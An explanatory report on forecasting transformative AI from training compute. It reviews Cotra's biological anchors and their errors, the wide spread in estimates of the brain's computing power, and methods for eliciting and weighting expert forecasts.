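The hardware Moravec predicted arrived roughly on time, but it didn't have the abilities of a person, because a fast computer still has to learn them. A single V100 running at full speed would need 10^10 seconds, more than 300 years, to perform the 10^24 FLOP of one human lifetime. Anyone who wanted to train a system in months needed thousands of times more computing power than it would take to run one.

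The assumptions in Cotra's 2020 forecast imply that the largest training run in 2025 would use about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Published estimates put xAI's Grok 4, released that year, at about 5 × 10^26, compared with about 2 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. Companies seldom disclose these numbers, so outsiders infer them from the chips and the training time. The forecast could also have come close because errors in Cotra's forecasts of spending and computing prices cancelled out. Still, few people in 2020 expected anyone to spend so much on a training run.

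Her dates have held up less well. By 2022, she had moved her median from 2050 to 2040. Alexander writes that most forecasts in early 2026 fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

### The input that was most wrong

Alexander's retrospective relies on John Crox's 2025 report card on a later version of the model. Tom Davidson made that version in 2023 by adding the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox compared the inputs with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of computing, but they had not accounted for training runs getting longer. Their largest error was the rate of algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30 per cent a year. Epoch AI's figure is 200 per cent, which means tripling each year.

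Together, the errors led them to expect the computing available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold each year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that is growth of 140,000-fold instead of 600-fold. With the corrected numbers, Davidson's model gives a median of 2030.

The earlier rough calculation shows how much of this comes from algorithms alone. If algorithms improve threefold a year from 2020 and everything else stays as Cotra assumed, the 2025 run is equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, and the affordable amount of computing passes the medium-horizon median in about 2032 instead of 2044. This ignores her limits on the total gain from algorithms, which would make the date later.

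Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major component of her estimate. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and found that the computing needed to match the 2012 result had halved about every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years because large groups of researchers had competed on image classification, whereas nobody can optimise directly for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet.

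Later estimates went the other way. For image recognition, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* finds that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling computing power every nine months. For language models, a widely used estimate from 2024 is that the computing power required halves every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months.

| Estimate | Time to halve the computing needed | Improvement per year |
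|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 24 to 36 months | 1.3 to 1.4 times |
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 16 months | 1.7 times |
| Epoch AI, image classifiers | 9 months | 2.5 times |
| Language models, 2024 estimate | 8 months (5 to 14) | 2.8 times (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Rate in Crox's comparison | about 8 months | 3 times |

Even for language models, the range of rates is wide. Algorithms improve about 19-fold in five years at 1.8 times a year, and more than 4,000-fold at 5.3 times a year. The rate also depends on the task, and Alexander notes that measured progress can differ tenfold between hard tasks and easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements.

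It isn't clear what these rates measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines the quantity as the fall in the training computing needed for a given level of capability, and calls "algorithmic progress" a poor name because better training data also count. The known improvements to algorithms seem too small to explain the total. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that mixture-of-experts designs, in which a model uses only part of itself for each token, roughly doubled efficiency, while five other well-known refinements together added less than 50 per cent. The post raises the mixture-of-experts gain to three-fold and allows another factor of two for tricks the researchers left out, which makes the total gain about nine-fold. Progress of three-fold a year would produce that much in two years. The rest has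 to come from other sources, such as better data or changes that allow models to handle longer texts.

If much of the gain came from data, it may not continue at the same rate or carry over to an algorithm modelled on the brain, which would already learn from little data. A forecast for brain-inspired AI therefore can't simply use the rate for language models.

Several people noticed the weakness before events exposed it. A blogger who writes as Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra had based the algorithmic forecast on one paper about image classifiers, though his main objection was that everything depended on computing continuing to get cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also criticised her for entering the halving times as fixed numbers. If she had entered them as distributions,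 the model would have given more probability to early dates, and a test of each input's influence would have shown how much the result depended on the halving times.

The corrected median of 2030 is still a forecast, and its agreement with other people's current expectations doesn't confirm it. The extrapolation may also be wrong in the opposite direction, by overestimating growth. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) forecasts that the growth of training computing will slow around 2029 as limits on investment and production start to constrain it.

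### After the first 10^24 FLOP

Training runs passed the lifetime anchor's starting figure long ago. Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. By the estimates above, training GPT-4 took about 20 human lifetimes of computing, and training Grok 4 took about 500.

None of these models has had an effect like that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra had in mind world economic growth of something like 30 per cent a year instead of 3. But the systems of 2026 are far more capable than those she knew. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long the tasks that a model completes half the time would take a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts the figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

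A model that succeeds half the time at tasks of that length still can't replace an employee who works towards a goal for months. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes argues that language models are not general intelligence, and that good test results hide large gaps in their ability to plan and carry out long projects on their own. METR's results show that models now have these gaps on fewer tasks, but METR's tasks have clear goals and many jobs don't.

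Alexander thinks METR's measurements rule out the short-horizon anchor, since models that handle tasks of seconds or minutes have not transformed the world. But METR's horizon is how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's is how much experience a model needs before the trainer can tell whether it has improved. A model may learn mostly by predicting one word at a time and still do a day's programming. If anything, that would support the short-horizon view that skills learned from quick feedback carry over to longer work, although companies now also train their models directly on longer tasks.

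Using as much computing as 500 human lifetimes has not produced a transformative system. How strongly this counts against Cotra's version of the lifetime anchor, which has a median of 10^28 FLOP, depends on how fast algorithms have improved. If they improved threefold a year, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, which is past the median and counts against the anchor. If they improved by only 30 per cent a year, it was equivalent to about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, and more than half of the distribution is still above that figure. In either case, a forecaster should shift some probability towards higher requirements.

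The starting figure is also uncertain. If matching the brain takes 10^17 FLOP/s instead of 10^15, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP, and training Grok 4 used only five times that. The training also produces different abilities from a person's education. A language model is trained on more text than anyone could read in a hundred lifetimes and learns something about almost every subject in print, but it may be worse than a child at learning a new game from a few tries.

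Byrnes claimed that a lifetime of computing would be enough for an algorithm that learns as the brain does. His version is untested, because no one has run such an algorithm, with 10^24 FLOP or any other amount. Large training runs with other algorithms can't refute it. Companies already own enough chips to test it many times over, but someone would first have to work out the algorithm.

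## Why do the estimates differ by so many orders of magnitude?

Any error in the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s carries over into forecasts of training or running costs. Published estimates for the human brain include both 10^15 and 10^21 FLOP/s. In 2020, when a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, an hour of computing would have cost about $36 at the lower rate and $36 million at the higher one.

Carlsmith reviewed the literature and found that many estimates were informal and came with little justification. Ralph Merkle, Robert Freitas and Max Tegmark multiplied the number of synapses by a firing rate, Paul Thagard counted proteins, and Tim Dettmers included computation inside dendrites.

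Two more recent estimates are also high. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) puts the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, much higher than Carlsmith's figures, and uses this range as its main guide to the computing needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI). *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025) estimates about 6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, based on a theory of how groups of neurons store information.

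| Author | Year | Unit | Method | Figure per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Neumann | 1958 | bits | 10^10 neurons × 14 signals per second | 10^11 |
| Merkle | 1989 | synaptic operations | 10^15 synapses × 10 spikes per second | 10^16 |
| Merkle | 1989 | synaptic operations | energy of nerve impulses | 2 × 10^15 |
| Merkle | 1989 | operations | scaling up from the retina | 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Freitas | 1996 | FLOP | 10^13 synapses × 10 spikes per second, in 64-bit numbers | 10^12 |
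| Bostrom | 1998 | operations | 5 × 10^14 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits | 10^17 |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | calculations | 10^14 synapses × 200 per second | 2 × 10^16 |
| Thagard | 2002 | calculations | counting proteins | 10^21 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | calculations | scaling up from programs that do the work of brain regions | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | calculations | 1,000 calculations for each signal at a synapse | 10^19 |
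| Sarpeshkar | 2010 | FLOP | about 50 FLOP per synaptic event | 6 × 10^16 |
| Dettmers | 2015 | FLOP | includes dendrites and other mechanisms | 10^21 |
| Tegmark | 2017 | FLOP | 10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second | 10^15 |
| Carlsmith | 2020 | FLOP | mechanistic method | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 2023 | FLOP | the brain as a guide to AGI | 10^20 to 10^21 |
| Ma and Guo | 2025 | FLOP | firing patterns in groups of neurons | 6 × 10^18 |

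The table leaves out most estimates for brain simulations, such as the levels in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, which go up to 10^43 FLOP/s.

### Questions, units and inputs

Kurzweil's figures from 2005 differ by four to five orders of magnitude because he was estimating two different things, so a lower figure and the higher one could both be right. The lower figures estimate the computing needed to do what the brain does. One of them starts from a program that represented the function of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum and needed about 10^8 calculations per second, or 10^4 per neuron. Multiplying by 10^11 neurons gives 10^15 calculations per second. The higher figure estimates the computing needed to simulate a brain closely enough to reproduce a personality. Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations for every signal at a synapse, to cover the way inputs interact in the dendrites, and called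 the resulting 10^19 calculations per second an upper bound.

Differences in units usually matter less, but they can change a figure by one or two orders of magnitude. Freitas estimated that the brain's synapses carry 10^14 bits per second. He divided by 64 because the largest supercomputers used 64-bit numbers, and got about 10^12 FLOP/s. Bostrom assumed that each signal carries 5 bits and counted every bit as an operation, for a total of 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as 10^17. Dividing by 64, as Freitas did, would have given 4 × 10^15. Both conversions are doubtful, because a program can apply a spike's effect with one addition whether the spike carries one bit or five.

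A 2012 study by Martins and colleagues gives two measures of the same activity, 4.3 × 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses per second and 5.5 × 10^16 bits per second. Someone who reads both as FLOP/s will mistake them for two estimates that differ by a factor of about 13.

The estimates also use different inputs. Bostrom assumed 100 signals per second at each synapse, while Tegmark assumed one. Estimates of the number of synapses vary even more, from Freitas's 10^13 to the 10^16 that the engineer Carver Mead used in 1990. Mead also seems to have made a mistake, since he multiplied 10^16 synapses by ten pulses per second and still got 10^16 operations. Better measurements can resolve such disagreements, and have partly done so. Few people would now defend an average of 100 spikes per second, because the brain could not supply the energy.

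### How much biology matters

The largest differences come from how much biological detail each author thinks a model needs. Carlsmith keeps the number of neurons at 10^11 and changes only the model of how each one fires, which can change the total by eight to eleven orders of magnitude. The total is 10^13 FLOP/s if each neuron is modelled as a simple unit of an artificial network, and about 10^21 if each is modelled with the seven-layer network that imitates a cortical neuron. Running the detailed simulation that this network was trained to imitate might take 10^24 FLOP/s, though he considers this figure especially rough.

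The same choice explains most of the gap between Tegmark and Thagard. Tegmark's total works out to about 10^4 operations per second per neuron, and Thagard's to about 10^10. Thagard's is higher because he considers treating each protein as a processor and puts roughly a billion proteins in each neuron. Estimates by a single researcher can differ even more. The neuroscientist Henry Markram has given about 10^18 FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation of the brain and about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s for a real-time simulation of its molecules.

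Justifying a figure like Thagard's for task performance would require showing that protein interactions change a neuron's signals in ways that no simpler model can summarise. Tegmark's figure also needs support, and he warned that it left out many poorly understood complications.

Ma and Guo use a different method and estimate that a human brain can hold 7.5 × 10^18 bytes, thousands of times more than the earlier estimates they cite. They simulated small groups of neurons and found that slightly different starting conditions often led to different repeating patterns of activity, which they treat as stored information. However, the simulations they describe in most detail had only five or ten neurons, and finding many patterns in such a group doesn't show that a brain uses them to think or remember.

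They also argue that their figure is reasonable because it fits within the Landauer limit, at an energy efficiency of 79 per cent. But any lower figure would fit too, and such high efficiency is hard to reconcile with how much energy a cortical spike uses.

### Who has to prove what

Neuroscientists agree that neurons contain elaborate chemistry and that dendrites do more than carry signals. They disagree about whether the evidence has to come from those who want to include such details in a model or from those who want to leave them out. Carlsmith noticed that some of the experts he consulted started from simple models and asked whether there was a strong reason to add anything, while others started from the full biology and asked whether there was a strong reason to omit anything.

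Markus Meister, who studies the retina, takes the first approach. He accepted that protein circuits could in theory perform complex chemical computations that matter to performance, but he wanted a reason to believe that they do. He also thought that people overestimate how sophisticated human tasks are. Researchers have measured only about 10 to 40 bits of information per second in various kinds of human movement. As with single neurons, though, a low output rate doesn't prove that the computation behind it is simple.

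Stephen Larson, by contrast, thought researchers should use worst-case estimates until they know how much the brain can be simplified, which he considered an open question. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020*, he was chief executive of MetaCell and a co-founder of OpenWorm, a project to simulate the worm *C. elegans*. His experience with the worm made him doubt that very simple neuron models would be enough.

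Scientists' fields may partly explain why their estimates differ. Researchers understand the retina's computations fairly well, whereas the OpenWorm project had spent years working on a tiny nervous system without reproducing most of what it does. Some experts also told Carlsmith that opinions on this subject, sometimes including their own, come partly from gut feeling or from assumptions learned in training.

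The starting point matters because the evidence is too weak to move anyone far from it. For example, simple models predicted most of the predictable spikes in some experiments on neurons in a dish. Someone who starts from simple models sees this as a success, wants to know whether the missing spikes affect behaviour, and stays near 10^15 FLOP/s. Someone who starts from the biology can reply that the experimenters bypassed the dendrites and that the missing spikes might be the important ones, and so may stay at 10^21 FLOP/s.

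Arguments from evolution have not settled the question either. Adam Marblestone suggested that the earliest neurons probably did something very simple, and that evolution is more likely to have recombined such parts than to have added complex computation to them. Erik De Schutter thought that evolution works by adding complexity, and that the complexity is there for good reasons. He also said that many common simplifications have no solid scientific foundation and are closer to "the way we do things".

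The popularity of simple models in neuroscience is only indirect evidence that they are enough. Detailed models are harder to run, fit to data and understand, so a researcher may use a simple one while believing that a full account of the brain will need more. Carlsmith distinguishes how to do neuroscience from how to predict what it will eventually find. A neuroscientist can reasonably keep a detail until it is proven unnecessary, but a forecaster has to choose a number before that proof exists. A forecaster who demands proof from only one side is assuming the answer in advance.

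Which estimate is cautious also depends on what it is used for. Someone buying hardware for a brain emulation mainly risks buying too little, so the cautious estimate is a high one. A low estimate may be the cautious one for someone preparing for the risks of advanced AI, where the danger is that the AI arrives earlier than expected.

### Why experiments have not settled it

To test a model of a neuron properly, researchers would need to know all of the cell's inputs and outputs. They cannot yet record or control all of a neuron's synapses at once, so they do not know what patterns of input it normally receives. A neuron may also have a few dozen of the 200 to 300 known types of ion channel, and techniques for measuring these channels have improved little in twenty years.

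These limits affect what neuroscientists look for. Konrad Kording said that they pay little attention to lasting changes in ion channels because current techniques measure them so badly. Evidence that a model needs more detail may therefore not appear until instruments improve, and its absence until then is only weak evidence that the detail is unnecessary.

Better data might still not be enough. Eric Jonas and Kording tested neuroscience methods on a simulated MOS 6502, the microprocessor in Carlsmith's Donkey Kong example. They could observe and change any part of it, and engineers already knew how it worked. The methods revealed interesting patterns but not how the chip processes information. If similar methods also fail to reveal how the brain is organised, researchers won't know which of its details they can safely leave out.

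The worm *C. elegans* would be a good animal for settling the argument because it has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Even if each neuron needed the seven-layer network, the whole worm would take 302 × 2 × 10^10, or about 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about 6 per cent of a V100's capacity. Researchers therefore have enough computing power to simulate the worm with most of the neuron models in this dispute. However, Larson told Carlsmith around 2020 that no model captured even half of the behaviour of the worm's nervous system.

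He suggested that a successful simulation, however detailed, would set an upper limit on the complexity required. Researchers could then remove one detail at a time and see when the simulated worm stopped behaving like a real one. Without a working model to start from, it is hard to tell whether a simulated worm behaves wrongly because its neurons are too simple or because their connection strengths are wrong. Even if a worm simulation succeeded completely, the findings might not apply to the human brain.

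### When agreement misleads

Many of the estimates below 10^17 come from the same calculation. Merkle, Mead, Freitas, Bostrom, Kurzweil and Tegmark all multiplied a number of synapses by a firing rate, with small variations. Carlsmith points out that if this approach is wrong, none of their figures is a good guide. For example, if each synaptic event takes 1,000 FLOP, every estimate that assumed one is too low by a factor of 1,000.

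Two estimates can also agree because differences in their assumptions cancel out. Merkle's 10^16 and Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 are close only because Merkle assumed ten times as many synapses and Kurzweil assumed a firing rate twenty times as high. With the same firing rate, their estimates would have differed tenfold.

A standard formula shows how little repetition helps when estimates share their errors. Suppose there are n estimates whose errors each have a standard deviation of s orders of magnitude, and any two errors have a correlation of r. The error of their average then has a standard deviation of

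s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

With nine estimates and s = 1.5, the standard error of their average is 0.5 if the errors are independent. If the correlation between errors, r, is 0.8, the standard error is about 1.4, hardly better than that of a single estimate. Nobody has measured r for these estimates, but it must be high among those that use the same method and the same textbook numbers.

Merkle's energy calculation is more independent because it doesn't need a measured firing rate. In *Brain limits*, a page on his website, he calculates the energy needed to send an impulse along a stretch of axon from the membrane's capacitance and the roughly 110 millivolts acting on the sodium ions. He combined this with the number of synapses per unit of distance to get about 2 × 10^15 synaptic operations per second. This supports the idea that the brain has far fewer synaptic events than Bostrom assumed, but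 it can't show how much computing one event represents. It also overlaps with Carlsmith's estimate, because Carlsmith relied on the brain's energy supply to choose his firing rates.

The estimates around 10^21 are similar in size but rest on different assumptions about what does the computing. Thagard counted proteins, and Dettmers included dendrites. Jack Tuszynski, a physicist, based his 2006 estimate on microtubules, the tiny tubes that help give a cell its shape. Evidence for Dettmers's view of dendrites would therefore not support Thagard's view of proteins.

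A figure can look better supported than it is when later forecasts reuse it. Cotra took her central value of 10^15 FLOP/s from Carlsmith's work, and others have since built on hers. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, calculates the share of tasks that AI can do from the computing available to train and run it, an approach its developers say was inspired by Moravec and Cotra. If a user bases the computing requirement for full automation on Cotra's brain-based anchors, that number rests on the same counts of synapses and spikes. Users can change the requirement to check how much a forecast depends on it.

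*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) forecasts how many AI systems will have traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality. One of its two methods projects the total capacity of AI chips and converts part of it into a number of minds by assuming how much computing each mind uses. For example, 10^24 FLOP/s could run a billion minds at 10^15 FLOP/s each, but only a thousand at 10^21. Shiller's digital minds don't have to match a human brain, so they might need much less than either figure. But if a forecaster assumed 10^15 and got a plausible number of minds, that would not be evidence that 10^15 was right.

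Moravec's retina estimate and the amount of computing a language model uses are more independent comparisons, since neither depends on how often neurons fire. Both have serious weaknesses as measures of the whole brain, but they can be used to check the synapse counts in a way that another synapse count cannot.

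## How should experts be asked?

Measurements cannot yet show how much of the brain's biology a model needs to include, so any estimate of the computing power required relies partly on experts' judgement. The best-known attempts to collect these judgements began with an informal poll in 2007.

### A workshop and a series of interviews

In May 2007, the Future of Humanity Institute invited experts to Oxford for two days to discuss whole brain emulation. The view that an emulation needs something between a spiking network (level 4 of the roadmap) and a model that also tracks small molecules (level 6) comes from an informal poll there. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought that early emulations might have to track protein complexes, although mature ones could mostly run at levels 4 and 5. The roadmap lists 13 participants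 but doesn't give the number polled. If all 13 answered, the four dissenters were almost a third of them.

The participants judged the level of detail needed, and the FLOP/s figures come from the roadmap's table, so their agreement on levels 4 to 6 still leaves a range from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. They disagreed about what it takes to capture a particular person's brain. John Fiala, who introduced the scale of levels, thought this required at least level 4, while others thought at least level 5. In the roadmap's table, level 5 requires 10,000 times as many FLOP/s as level 4.

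One participant, the neuroscientist Randal Koene, later gave an answer that does not fit such a poll. In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), he expected an emulation to involve a range of levels. He guessed, strictly as a hunch, that researchers would collect most of their data about the brain at one level and go deeper in certain places or at certain times. He also complained that the roadmap dealt almost entirely with scanning the brain's structure and hardly covered how to infer what a piece of tissue does from its input and output signals.

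Carlsmith consulted many more people and recorded their reasons. He thanks 25 people in neuroscience and eight in other fields, and he published notes of the conversations after the experts approved them. Readers can therefore check which arguments support a figure, which they can't do for the workshop poll. But the probabilities in his study are his own synthesis of what he heard and read.

He did not rigorously try to find a representative sample. His choice of interviewees depended partly on who was willing to talk about the subject, whom earlier interviewees recommended, and who had some connection with his professional circle. He thinks this may have favoured people sympathetic to lower figures. Nobody knows how large the bias is, because nobody has asked a broader group the same questions. The interviews are also not fully independent of the workshop, since Anders Sandberg and the economist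 Robin Hanson took part in both.

### Aguirre's question

Since 2019, anyone has been able to give a probability distribution for the computing requirement on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. In *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?* (2019), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, one of the site's founders, asks for the computing power needed to replicate human-level intelligence at about human speed. Forecasters are to assume that by 2075 someone has emulated a full brain, an AI has passed a strong Turing test, or a computer has reached parity with human intelligence. To settle the question, someone must then publish an estimate accurate to within a factor of five. Aguirre wrote the question mainly to gather estimates.

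By November 2025, 126 people had answered the question, which Metaculus (2019) now words as one about the computing power needed to replicate "human mental capability". Their combined distribution was:

| Computing power (FLOP/s) | Probability that the answer is lower |
|---|---|
| 10^12 | 7% |
| 3.5 × 10^14 | 25% |
| 1.6 × 10^17 | 50% |
| 5.4 × 10^19 | 75% |
| 10^26 | 96% |

The middle half of the distribution covers more than five orders of magnitude. By February 2025, when Anthony Aguirre's question had 122 forecasters, the median had hardly moved, at 1.1 × 10^17.

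Part of this spread comes from the wording. Running a language model with 49 billion active parameters takes about 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, while the simplest human emulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' work needs about 10^19. The correct answer could therefore be a million times lower if such a language model passes the Turing test than if an emulation arrives first, so forecasters have to predict which event will happen as well as how much computing it will take. Emulation probably contributes little to the combined distribution, because forecasters on another page, Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), give it only a 1 per cent chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence.

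### A survey of neuroscientists

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, ran the largest survey on a closely related subject. They asked neuroscientists where the brain stores long-term memories and whether structure alone would be enough to recover them. Between August and October 2024, they emailed researchers who had published on memory traces and people who had presented at the computational and systems neuroscience conference COSYNE, offering $75 to the first group and $20 to the second. They received 312 responses, including 33 from the memory researchers, with response rates of 12.1 per cent for the memory researchers and 7.3 per cent for the COSYNE group. About three quarters of respondents finished all the compulsory questions. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited how much more often emulation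 enthusiasts responded than others.

The survey asked about biological detail, not FLOP/s, and the answers to two of its questions seem to conflict. In one, 70.5 per cent of respondents agreed that long-term memory depends mainly on the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, rather than on molecular details. In the other, a majority thought that, in at least some instances, a scan would have to capture the types and locations of individual biomolecules to read out a memory.

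Both answers can be right. If a synapse's strength depends on how many receptors it has, a scan may have to count receptors, but the model built from the scan needs only one number for the strength. Koene likewise thought that a good emulation would probably need deeper data to set its parameters, but that the running model might need more depth only in some cases. The distinction greatly affects computing needs, because a model with one number per synapse can run at level 4, but a model that follows molecules cannot. Anyone asking experts about "the level of detail needed" should therefore specify whether they mean detail in the scan or in the running model.

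Respondents also disagreed about whether a brain preserved with chemicals and cold would still contain memories that someone could in theory decode. The median probability was 41 per cent, but few people gave an answer near it, and most answers clustered around 10 and 75 per cent. Self-reported expertise in memory, preservation or neural modelling made no significant difference to the answers. People's own answers correlated strongly (0.76) with what they thought their colleagues would say, so many respondents on each side probably believed their view was the usual one.

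The median neuroscientist surveyed gave a 50% chance of emulating a worm by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. Metaculus forecasters put the human date at 2073. Some of this half-century gap may come from the answer format, since the neuroscientists had to choose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150.

Wording can also make such forecasts hard to check. In 2014, Koene thought the first draft emulation of a fruit fly's brain could come in 15 to 17 years at the earliest, or 2029 to 2031. Whether he was too pessimistic by five years depends on whether the Berkeley model of 2024, which reproduces taste and grooming circuits, counts as an emulation.

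### What a forecasting tournament got wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, which tested forecasters on quantities that researchers could soon measure. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments. They made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them. Three of the questions resemble inputs to Cotra's model of when companies could afford to train transformative AI, and about 30 superforecasters answered each of them. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the forecasts with Cotra's numbers.

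| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster | Epoch AI's later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 | higher than both by 2023 |
| Time for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | covers decades still to come |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | $60 million in 2023 |
| Time for spending on it to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | covers decades still to come |
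| Time for better algorithms to halve the computing needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years (image classifiers) | 9 months (image classifiers) |

The first row overstates the disagreement, because the superforecasters had to predict retail prices and Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. Even so, the superforecasters proved too pessimistic about prices and spending within a year of the tournament's end. They predicted algorithmic progress more accurately than Cotra, but still expected it to be about half as fast as Epoch AI measured.

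The superforecasters' error in forecasting spending looks larger now. Training Grok 4 in 2025 took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At Cotra's price for computing, that would have cost about $130 million, nearly four times the superforecasters' figure for 2024. At the price the superforecasters expected for 2025, it would have cost about $600 million. Their forecasts imply that the largest run would cost only about $300 million in 2050.

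With the superforecasters' numbers, Cotra's model gives a median date for transformative AI of about 2090 instead of 2050, and a 35 per cent chance of it by 2070. When the organisers asked directly for the chance by 2070, the median superforecaster gave less than 4 per cent. Most of them evidently did not believe the model, so few people in the tournament held the view it produces from their numbers.

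Each team wrote down its reasons, which show where the spending forecast went wrong. Hadshar quotes teams that started from the cost of existing projects and applied a modest multiplier. One team thought training costs had been stuck around $10 million for several years, and others expected a shortage of data or tighter budgets to limit spending. Cotra instead asked how much a company could afford if it believed the result would be very valuable.

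The organisers have since scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the actual outcomes, and AI experts 24.6 per cent. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat a simple extrapolation of the trend.

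*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports that participants' views converged very little over the whole tournament, despite debate. Accuracy on the short-run questions was also unrelated to people's views of long-run risks, so it gave no reason to prefer either side.

### A quantity that nobody may ever observe

The tournament had no question about the computing requirement itself. Such a question would have been hard to score, because scoring works only if there is an outcome to compare the forecasts with. A scoring rule rewards forecasters who give high probability to what happens, and a well-designed one makes honesty their best strategy.

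If a machine in 2035 does everything a person can using 10^16 FLOP/s, that will show only that the minimum computing power needed is no higher than 10^16. If a machine fails at 10^13 FLOP/s, the minimum could still be 10^13 or lower, because the software might be at fault. Forecasters may therefore wait decades and still not learn the minimum.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a similar problem with forecasts of human extinction, where feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with the group would give quick feedback, but it would also encourage them to guess what others will say.

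A partial solution is to ask experts to predict something that researchers can measure soon and that the two sides disagree about. For example, forecasters could predict the size of the smallest network published by 2030 that matches the simulated pyramidal cell. The smallest so far has about 8,100 parameters. Someone who expects 500 and someone who expects no further reduction probably also disagree about how much computing power the whole brain requires. But even a very small network wouldn't explain learning or the cell's other functions, so it would settle only part of the dispute.

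### Cooke's classical model

In fields such as nuclear safety and volcanology, decision-makers often need numbers that nobody can measure in time. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for such cases, called the classical model, and described it in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). He asks experts about the unknown quantity and about perhaps ten others from the same field whose true values he knows and they do not. For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. The expert should think the true value has a 5 per cent chance of being below the first number and an even chance of being below the second.

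These three numbers divide the possible values into four bins, which should catch 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true answers. Cooke measures how far an expert's results are from this with

D = Σ s × ln(s/p)

where p is the share of answers that should fall in a bin and s is the share that did. With N questions, he compares 2 × N × D with a standard statistical distribution (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). The result is an accuracy score, which is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by bad luck.

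Suppose Anna and Ben each answer ten questions. The true answers fall into Anna's four bins 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, and into Ben's 3, 2, 2 and 3 times. Anna's D is 0.044 and her score is about 0.83. Ben's D is 0.75 and his score is about 0.002, because his 90 per cent intervals contained the true answer only four times out of ten.

An expert could do fairly well on this test by always giving enormous intervals, so Cooke multiplies the accuracy score by an information score, which measures how much more concentrated the expert's distribution is than a flat one over the range that all the answers cover. If that range is ten orders of magnitude, intervals six orders wide score about 0.23 and intervals two orders wide score about 1.15. If Anna gives the wide intervals and Ben the narrow ones, her weight is still about 90 times his. Analysts usually also set a minimum accuracy score and give no weight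 to experts who fall below it.

### Overconfidence, and whether weighting helps

Ben's result is common. Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies that used the classical model, in which 320 experts answered questions about their own subjects. About 70 per cent of the experts had accuracy scores below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis.

The way a question is asked can reduce experts' overconfidence. In 2010, Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues asked epidemiologists and ecologists for realistic lowest and highest values, then a best guess, and then how confident they were that the truth lay between the two limits. When the researchers adjusted the intervals to 80 per cent confidence, the intervals contained the true value 68 per cent of the time, which is still too low but better than in most earlier studies.

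Researchers disagreed for years about whether performance weights beat equal weights. A fair test requires computing the weights from some of the calibration questions and checking the forecasts on the others. Robert Clemen did this in 2008 for 14 studies and found that performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke used a more thorough method on their 33 studies and found that performance weights did better in 26. If the two kinds of weights were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur less than once in 500 tries.

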